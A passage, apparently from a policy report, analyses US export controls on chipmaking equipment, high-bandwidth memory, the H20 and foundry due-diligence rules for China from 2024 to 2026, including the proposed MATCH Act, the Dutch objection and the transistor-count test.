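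With a countrywide control, officials need to know only what the machine is, and buyers gain nothing by using a front company. The drawback, as with the 45-nanometre threshold that Khan and Flynn proposed, is that equipment makers lose sales to factories that make only ordinary chips. A countrywide control on sales also does not affect machines already in China. To affect those, a government has to restrict maintenance and parts, which requires knowing which factories to refuse.

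### The MATCH Act

In 2026, members of Congress proposed using both kinds of control together in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The Act was not law as of 9 December 2026. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill, released the day before, both contained it, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). A vote was possible that week.

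By contrast, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) cited Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, who thought the Act was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill. But IO+ published this on the morning of 8 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes the Act, is time-stamped 5:30 that afternoon. Gallego's doubt about its inclusion in the drafts was therefore out of date by the evening, though Congress could still change or remove it.

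The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* went through several versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of 27 March 2026 gave officials 60 days to list all "covered" equipment. A machine would qualify if no country of concern produced it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test resembles CSET's criterion that an input should be hard to replace, but the draft did not include CSET's criterion that fabs should use the input mainly for advanced chips, so a machine could qualify even if most buyers wanted it for older processes.

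The March draft also put some machines on the list in advance. It included all immersion lithography machines "regardless of overlay", which would have removed the distinction between the 1980i and its successors. It also included cryogenic etching machines, which chill the wafer far below freezing so that the plasma can cut very deep, narrow holes with straight sides. Manufacturers use them mainly for NAND flash with hundreds of layers. Lawmakers later dropped the automatic ban on cryogenic etching machines, which are less closely tied to AI processors than lithography machines are. Officials could still add them after a review.

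The countrywide control would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. For Chinese companies, the March draft went well beyond equipment. It would have barred the supply of all goods within reach of US law, and all servicing, to any factory that makes advanced-node chips. The ban would also have covered every Chinese toolmaker and any factory that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong had ever owned or controlled, even one that makes only old types of chip. It would have extended to firms with a joint venture or research agreement with any of these companies.

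The deadline for allies is the most disputed part. Under the March draft, the United States would ask the countries that make the equipment to adopt matching controls. If any had not done so after 150 days, BIS would have to apply American controls to that country's machines. The draft based this authority on any American content, or on a chip inside the machine that presumably came from a factory with American tools, so the controls could reach almost every machine.

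An amendment of June 2026 was gentler on the allies:

| Provision | House draft, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of chokepoint equipment | Within 60 days | Within 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Goods for covered factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with denial | Licence required |

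The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also provided for a more detailed review, in which officials would have to submit to Congress the analysis behind each item and decide how to judge whether a Chinese product is comparable. It stated that nothing in the Act directs officials to subject American companies to controls that allies do not match in practice. Stan reports that the version in the December defence bill returned to the 150-day deadline. That version requires a licence for servicing, keeps the exemption for foreign-owned factories and expires after five years.

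The sponsors base their case on the two gaps already described. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts calls the existing controls a patchwork that China "easily bypasses using front companies". He adds that American rules are stricter than those of allies, which puts American firms last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China has bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools through such gaps, and describes chipmaking equipment as the largest Dutch export to China. Khan, who served on the National Security Council after his work at CSET, also supports the Act. In 2021 he called the foreign direct product rule a last resort, and the Act is consistent with that view because it puts diplomacy first and sets a deadline for it.

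BIS updated the equipment controls every year from 2022 to 2024 and then stopped, and a president can relax them at any time. ChinaTalk argues that a statute would also remove that option and give American negotiators a reason to refuse Chinese requests for concessions on equipment. It calls the resulting controls almost immutable, which seems too strong for an act that expires after five years and leaves enforcement to the administration.

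### Servicing and spare parts

A ban on servicing could affect Chinese production sooner than any limit on sales, because it would reach the machines that fabs already have. Under the March draft, servicing includes repairs, remote work, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

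ChinaTalk itself doubts this, because the engineers who maintain the machines are mostly Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or through subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. Engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere come in for a few specialised repairs, and they would be harder to replace.

Chinese chipmakers have fared differently after losing foreign support. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2018 when its foreign suppliers withdrew, but it was still installing its equipment and had little experience of running it. YMTC kept making memory chips after losing its American engineers in October 2022. This suggests that local engineers may be able to keep a plant running without American help, though YMTC still had Japanese and Dutch support.

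Parts may matter more than engineers. The laser in an immersion machine fires thousands of pulses a second, uses up its gas and wears out. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply these lasers. ChinaTalk finds the Act too vague to tell whether the two companies could keep delivering them, and expects the administration to enforce only what it must. The Chinese firm Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts.

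The June amendment deals with this more directly by calling for officials to assess particular components as possible chokepoints. Its examples include light sources and optics for lithography, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with an electric charge. They also include the generators that supply radio-frequency power to the plasma in an etching machine, and the matching networks that keep the plasma from reflecting this power back. Controls on such components would affect both repairs and Chinese toolmakers that build foreign components into their own machines.

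The likely effect therefore differs by type of machine. Chinese firms can already make many etching and deposition tools, so a fab that lost its Tokyo Electron machines could replace some of them, though probably with slower ones and not all at once. It has no comparable substitute for an ASML immersion machine. According to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if those machines failed. The case for the servicing ban depends heavily on how long local engineers could keep them running, which is still untested.

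### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. It formally rejected the Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government described the Act's reach as unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The European trade commissioner has also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

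The economic risk is considerable but probably bearable. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the Act could threaten 5 to 7 billion euros of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 percent of the company's 2025 revenue, but that ASML could replace most of those sales because other customers want its machines. Khan and Flynn made the same argument in 2020, and it is more convincing in 2026, at least while the shortage of chips lasts. ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, which would be harder to offset. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government had already condemned the plan in July.

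A 1982 dispute suggests how allies might respond. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies on their territory to continue, and the United States withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk cites this case but considers the MATCH Act less provocative, because negotiations over equipment have gone on for years and the Netherlands and Japan already tolerate some American enforcement abroad. It also points out that Western Europe wanted the pipeline for its energy supply, whereas the Act threatens the sales of particular companies.

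Those differences make open defiance less likely, but the Act would still require more cooperation than the pipeline sanctions did. American officials cannot easily tell whether an ASML engineer has repaired a machine in Shanghai or advised a former colleague by phone. They would depend on Dutch and Japanese authorities to investigate, and those authorities would have little reason to be thorough if their governments saw the rule as an intrusion.

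## Memory becomes a controlled quantity, 2024 and 2025

SMIC can make processor dies with its immersion machines, but an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2024, Chinese designers of AI chips imported their HBM, and American rules did not yet stop these imports or limit the memory in finished chips such as Nvidia's H20. The United States began to control separate stacks of HBM in December 2024 and finished chips with fast memory in April 2025.

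### How memory limits the speed of an answer

A language model answers a question in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and uses each of the model's weights (its stored numbers) many times. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Qwen3, a Chinese model, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

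For each token, the chip fetches only the weights that the model uses, called the active weights. Many models consist of separate "experts" and use a few at a time. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

For a single user, memory sets a simple ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

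Take a model with 70 billion active weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, and the H100 has 3.35. The ceilings are therefore

H20: 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens per second

The H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100, although it has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts the advantage at 20 percent more tokens per second at peak.

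Operators usually process requests from many users together, in a batch. The chip then fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone, so total output rises with the number of users until the arithmetic units are fully busy. Patel and Singh express this with the roofline model:

operations per second = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations it does per byte fetched. Arithmetic becomes the limit when I exceeds P / B. At 8 bits the H20 does 296 trillion operations per second, so P / B is 74. Each weight in the example takes one byte and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second and reaches its limit at about 295 users.

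| Users served at once | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,130 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, and with 300 it produces nearly seven times as much. The H100 is also faster in prefill, where a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes at least 0.14 seconds, compared with at least 0.95 seconds on the H20.

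These figures exclude the key-value cache, which stores data computed from the conversation so far. Each user has a separate cache, and the chip must read it for every token, so batching does not reduce this work. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

Caches also take up memory. After loading 70 gigabytes of weights, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for about 20 conversations of 4,000 tokens, while an H100 has 10, enough for 7. Operators can make more room by spreading a model over several chips, but reading all the caches still slows the H100 more than the H20. With conversations of this length, the H100 would need well over a hundred users to overtake the H20.

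The H20 is therefore better than the H100 for writing long answers, unless the batch is very large, but the H100 is much better for prefill and training. An operator with both chips can use each for the work it does better, because prefill and decode often run on different servers, as Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

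Long answers became more common with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they reply. *TileLens* (2026) describes decode as the main source of delay for this reason.

### How HBM is made

HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. A standard DDR5 memory module for a server has 64 data lines, each carrying 6.4 billion bits per second, for a total of 51 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines, so at the same speed per line it delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires, so HBM needs the finely wired base that it shares with the processor.

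A manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die on a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then glues the wafer face down to a carrier and grinds the back, thinning the wafer from about 775 micrometres to a few tens. A final etch removes the silicon still covering the ends of the copper. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven, and the etching machine has to correct for this or some connections will fail.

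After sawing up the wafer, the manufacturer stacks the dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the one below. SK Hynix melts all the bumps in a stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid compound. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press them together with heat.

Testing before assembly removes most bad dies, but one bad joint can still ruin a stack of good dies. If 99 percent of the bonding steps succeed, 92 percent of eight-die stacks will work and 85 percent of sixteen-die stacks. If 95 percent succeed, the figures are 66 and 44 percent. A newcomer to HBM must therefore master making DRAM and bond the dies with very few failures.

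Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the rise in HBM's price to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies.

HBM fits CSET's criteria for a chokepoint well. The three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are all headquartered in the United States or an allied country. Its price discourages companies from using it where ordinary memory would do, so a control affects few other products. It is also hard to do without. Ma and Patterson describe how two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid HBM by filling their chips with SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor die. Language models soon became too large for the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

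### The limit of December 2024

The rule that BIS issued on 2 December 2024 defines controlled HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second / area of the stack or package in square millimetres

A stack needs a licence for China if the result is greater than 2. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. Ma and Patterson's figures for bandwidth make it possible to work out how large a stack of each generation would have to be to avoid the control:

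| Generation | Year introduced | Maximum bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area at which density would fall to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 64 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 627 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

Actual stacks are much smaller. A first-generation stack covers about 40 square millimetres, an HBM2 stack about 92, and later ones somewhat more than 100. Even the oldest generation exceeds the limit. HBM3 has more than three times the permitted density, so a manufacturer would have to slow it down by over two thirds to sell it freely in China. The fastest memory chips on gaming cards have a density below 1, so the limit clearly separates HBM from ordinary memory.

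BIS used density because, as with processors, dividing a product into smaller ones doesn't change its density. If the limit had been 500 gigabytes per second for each stack, a chip designer could have replaced one HBM3 stack with two of half the size and half the speed, at little extra cost. The definition also covers any DRAM above the density limit, whether or not it meets the industry's official HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid the controls with a slightly different design.

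The rule excludes HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the product's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the limits on TPP and performance density already covered such chips. But those limits did not cover the H20, whose TPP was just low enough to avoid them. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import HBM3 stacks but could buy the same kind of memory inside an H20 without one.

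BIS also restricted two kinds of etching machine used to make HBM. One cuts the holes for the vertical connections. The rule covers it if it can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2 percent variation. BIS chose the speed and variation limits because mass production requires speed and consistency. The other machine exposes the copper on the back of the thinned wafer.

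### The licence exception

Some American and allied companies send HBM to China solely to be packaged with their own processors. BIS created a licence exception for them, with conditions meant to prevent the memory from being diverted on the way. The exception covers only stacks with a density below 3.3. An HBM2 stack running at its top speed has a density of almost exactly 3.3, and slower versions have less, so the exception covers most HBM2 but not the newer generations used in leading AI chips.

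The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally. It must sell the HBM directly to the company that designed the finished chip and ship it directly to the packaging site. If an American or allied company runs the site, that company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. Either way, the memory cannot go to a factory in China that makes advanced-node chips.

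Suppose a seller ships 10,000 HBM stacks and gets back chips containing 9,850. The difference is 1.5 percent, above the 1 percent the exception allows. The seller must explain the gap before it ships any more, or report it to BIS within 60 days. The stacks can be counted because HBM is easy to see in a finished package and is not used up in production. BIS expected only about ten such reports a year.

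### Stockpiling before the rule

The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the plan leaked nearly six months before BIS issued the rule, and that Huawei used the time to store at least a year's supply of HBM. Exporters then had until 31 December to comply. IFP argues for tighter controls, and its figure for Huawei is an estimate, but Chinese buyers certainly had a strong incentive to stockpile.

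HBM is also easier to stockpile than chipmaking equipment, since a warehouse can hold millions of stacks for years. IFP estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's stockpile of components might be enough for about one million of its Ascend 910C AI chips. The HBM control could therefore have little effect on Huawei's production until the stockpile ran low.

### The licence requirement for the H20

The government gave much less warning when it restricted the H20. On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia that sales to China, and to companies headquartered there, now needed a licence. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors, reports that the requirement also covers any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". AMD (2025) disclosed that a new requirement applied to its MI308 and might cost it up to $800 million.

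Nvidia's filing names the quantities but gives no limits for them. The figures in circulation come from a notice that Intel sent to its customers, which the Financial Times obtained. According to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) and Reuters' *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a chip needs a licence if it reaches any of three limits:

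| Quantity | Reported limit (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input and output bandwidth | 1,100 | About 900 over its links to other chips |
| Both together | 1,700 | About 4,900 |

The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit, but its links alone would not bring it under control. The investment bank Jefferies independently put the cap on memory bandwidth at 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes per second, according to techpartner.news' *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China*. That range is closer to Intel's combined limit than to its memory limit, so Jefferies may have estimated what a chip with slow links could reach. Intel's figures are probably the better guide because Intel had to apply them to its own products.

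A later Nvidia product supports the reports of a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. In August 2025 the company introduced the RTX 5090 D V2, a new version of its best gaming card for China, with bandwidth cut from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344.

BIS imposed the requirement through private "is informed" letters to manufacturers, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach Consistent with US-China Framework Agreement*. A letter takes effect on receipt, which leaves customers little time to stockpile. But it binds only the company that receives it, and other manufacturers may not know the limits.

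The government justified the limit on memory in individual chips with a control on supplying chips for supercomputers in China. The regulations define a supercomputer partly by its capacity for 32-bit arithmetic, and IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million. To stay below the threshold, they would have had to divide the chips among nearly 500 data centres, which IFP considered very unlikely.

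NVIDIA (2025) later reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected.

### Arguments over the H20

Supporters of the requirement argued that the H20 exploited a gap in the 2023 rule. Lennart Heim, who researches AI computing power, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". Twenty former national security officials and experts called the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in an open letter reported in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*.

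The 1.3 million chips on order would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM, so the order would also have delivered about 125 million gigabytes of the memory that BIS had just restricted. IFP proposed that BIS close this gap with a public rule that either restricts data-centre chips containing controlled HBM or adds memory bandwidth to the existing limits. The first option would need no new threshold, while the second would be easier to adjust as chips improve.

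IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so stopping the Chinese orders would free manufacturing capacity for American customers. This is plausible for chips that Nvidia had not yet started to make, but it does not apply to finished H20s, because Nvidia probably would not have written off $4.5 billion if other customers had wanted them.

Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reported that the restriction could hasten China's efforts to make its own chips. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that more Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent before the 2022 controls to 50 percent. Most of that fall must have come before April 2025, while the H20 was still on sale, so keeping the chip available had not protected Nvidia's position.

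Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* makes a related argument, which the Trump administration later adopted: if the United States keeps a limit fixed, it gives up the whole Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei can make a chip that reaches the limit. This is a good reason to review limits regularly, but the strength of the argument in 2025 depended on how many chips Huawei could make. IFP put the Ascend 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's performance in inference and expected shortages of HBM and processor dies to limit its production. If IFP was right, the two memory controls reinforced each other, because the restriction on HBM stacks made it harder for Huawei to replace the missing H20s.

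IFP's claim that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference holds only when memory is the limit. A company answering short questions from many users at once would still get far more from an H100. But Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so the relevant comparison was with Huawei's chips, and the H20's memory gave it a clear advantage over them.

The government changed course in July 2025 and said it would license H20 sales, but BIS kept memory bandwidth as a criterion. In January 2026, it published a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second for chips it would consider case by case (BIS, 2026).

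## Checking what foundries make for their customers, 2024 to 2026

Huawei's stockpile of memory was useful only because the company also had processor dies, many of which came from TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. But a foundry depends on its customers to tell it who a chip is for, and if another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

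### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI chips, and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government. Reuters soon reported that TSMC had stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

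Outside estimates range from two to three million dies. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them, while Heim put the number at almost three million. The newer Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so even two million would be enough for a million chips, before any losses in packaging. A million 910Cs would match 600,000 H100s at inference, based on IFP's estimate of the 910C's performance.

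According to Reuters, the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nanometres or finer from 11 November. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo and 15 other organisations in China and Singapore on the Entity List.

BIS had already tried to help foundries recognise such orders. In a 2023 rule, it told them to investigate if a product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. This warning sign would probably not have applied to Huawei's die, which covers about 665 square millimetres. If its transistors are as closely packed as those of Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nanometres, the die has about 44 billion. It also has no HBM before packaging.

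The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the performance limits, and that the warning sign gave foundries no guidance on them. It also said that a foundry can't simply look at the design, because contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's files, and even with the files it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be.

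### The presumption of January 2025

The rule that BIS published on 16 January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries and packaging companies must now presume that every advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The rule uses the same 16- or 14-nanometre test as the equipment controls, so a foundry always knows whether its own process qualifies.

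The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption, one of which depends on who designed the chip. BIS listed 33 approved designers, such as Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. A foundry may accept these designers' own statements about a chip's performance. BIS also created a temporary category of "authorised" designers, for companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries with no parent company in Macau or a country in group D:5. The foundry must have these customers complete a questionnaire and tell BIS every quarter which chips they bought and how many.

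After 13 April 2026, chip designers were due to lose authorised status unless they applied for approval, and applying would preserve it for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

The other two ways depend on the chip's transistor count. If the foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, the foundry can state that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If one of 24 approved packaging companies packages it, that company can make the same statement. Neither way requires the designer to have any special status, so a Chinese company could use either one until November 2026.

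The limit is 30 billion transistors for packages with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, when 35 billion presumably still applies.) Ordinary processors gain transistors with every generation, so a fixed limit would gradually cover more of them. Few of them use HBM, so packages with HBM don't need the increase.

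When a chip fails all three tests, the foundry needs the same licence as for an H100. In January 2025 this meant a licence for any destination, because another new regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, had extended the requirement for AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule had also absorbed the older requirement for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so it was unclear whether that requirement still applied until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed a year later that it did.

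BIS expected the foundry rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year. Most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in countries whose companies could qualify as authorised, and nearly all other customers could rely on the transistor count.

### Counting transistors

BIS chose the transistor count because the companies handling the chip can establish it themselves, without counting anything. For each die, the rule defines

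approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

where the density is the number of transistors that the process can fit on a square millimetre. A foundry knows the density of its process and measures the area of every die it makes. The packaging company knows which dies go into the package, so it can add up the results.

The following table applies the formula to four chips that TSMC has made, using published estimates of its densities:

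| Chip | Process | Density (million per mm²) | Die area (mm²) | Count under the rule (billion) | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1, a phone processor | 3 nm | 215 | 109 | 23 | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 | 5 nm family | 138 | 294 | 41 | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 7 nm | 91 | 665 | 61 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm family | 138 | 814 | 112 | No |

The formula overstates a chip's transistor count because no real chip fills its whole area at the highest density the process allows. Xiaomi reports 19 billion transistors for its phone processor, and Nvidia reports 36 billion for the L4 and 80 billion for the H100, all below the formula's estimates. The overestimate makes chips more likely to fall under the controls. The formula would have put Huawei's die well above even the old warning level of 50 billion.

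For any one process, the limit on transistors is in effect a limit on area. A package reaches 30 billion transistors with about 330 square millimetres of silicon at 7 nanometres, 217 at 5 nanometres and 140 at 3 nanometres. At 16 nanometres it would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than the biggest die a lithography machine can print, so a single 16-nanometre die always stays under the limit.

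BIS wrote that a package below the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. This is right for phone processors, but a designer trying to get round the rule could make a capable AI chip with 217 square millimetres at 5 nanometres. At the H100's performance density of 19.4, a die of that size would have a TPP of about 4,200. It would need a licence for China as a data-centre chip, since the lowest TPP limit is 1,600, yet its transistor count would be low enough to pass BIS's test. Four of these dies together would slightly exceed an H100 in arithmetic speed.

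Passing the transistor count removes only the presumption that a chip exceeds the performance limits. A foundry that knows the chip exceeds them still needs a licence. But BIS introduced the presumption because foundries often don't know, and a designer willing to lie about performance could get such a chip made by keeping the die small enough to pass the count.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked BIS for several changes in March 2025. The most important was an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The association suggested excluding chips with HBM or direct connections between dies from this exemption if BIS was worried that buyers might combine small chips.

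The exemption would have carried little risk. At 5 nanometres, 10 billion transistors occupy 72 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, a die of that size has a TPP of about 1,400, below every limit in 3A090. A more efficient design on a newer process might exceed 1,600, so BIS would have to review the exemption's threshold from time to time.

The association also asked BIS to exempt prototype wafers that carry designs from several customers, or at least to allow each customer 600 dies or ten wafers per production run. Foundries often make these shared wafers to split the cost among customers, each of whom receives a few hundred dies to test. The association argued correctly that 600 dies are too few for a large training cluster. But they are enough to find the faults in a design before ordering it in volume, and a Chinese company might place that larger order with SMIC.

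The association also pointed out that a foundry needs an approved packaging company's statement about the finished package before shipping wafers to that company. The package does not exist at that point, so the packaging company can only describe what it plans to build, partly from details that the foundry has to supply.

Finally, the association asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the surface of the wafer even during manufacture. This would have weakened the rule, because someone would have had to identify the dummies in the design file to subtract them. BIS had chosen a formula that treats all silicon alike so that the rule would not depend on such files.

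### The change of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals mostly with data centres, but it also stops certain designers from using the transistor-count routes. BIS says the change applies to designers in places where AI chips require a licence, and gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that have advanced chips made in third countries. Morrison Foerster adds that the change can apply based on either where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

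*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the exclusion covers China, Russia and the other countries that already faced the licence requirement. It reports that the exclusion also covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the same rule added. According to the article, the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and dividing their designs into chips below the limit.

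Designers in different countries now have very different options:

| Designer and its parent company based in | Approved or authorised status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Available | Available |
| Singapore | Can apply for approval | Closed |
| China | Not eligible | Closed |

A Chinese designer can now generally have an advanced logic chip made abroad only with an individual licence. The size of the chip no longer matters.

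BIS made the text public on 16 November, three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster reports a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. But foundries must have had many unfinished orders accepted under the old conditions.

TSMC's only public statement was that it knew of the rule and would comply with it as applicable. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC told customers that it had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until they obtain licences. They said it generally limits Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging.

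On this account, TSMC is being stricter than the presumption requires, since the presumption does not cover planar chips at 28 or 40 nanometres. The company has good reason to be cautious after the Sophgo affair. It is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even for orders placed through Europe, Japan or the United States.

It is less clear how much trade has stopped. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that Samsung had also paused some shipments. The report named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers. Samsung did not stop all deliveries to them, and the amount it held back is unconfirmed. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held back shipments to some designers outside China. That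 would fit the rule, which also covers Singapore and four other countries.

The effects extend beyond AI chips. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars, some made with decade-old processes. Press reports mention a lost exemption for chips with non-AI uses. The January 2025 rule contained no exemption worded that way, but phone processors such as Xiaomi's were effectively exempt because they passed its transistor-count test.

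The damage to phone production may be limited, because most Chinese phone makers other than Huawei buy many of their processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, both approved designers. Companies that design their own processors are more exposed. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production.

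### A real gap and a broad remedy

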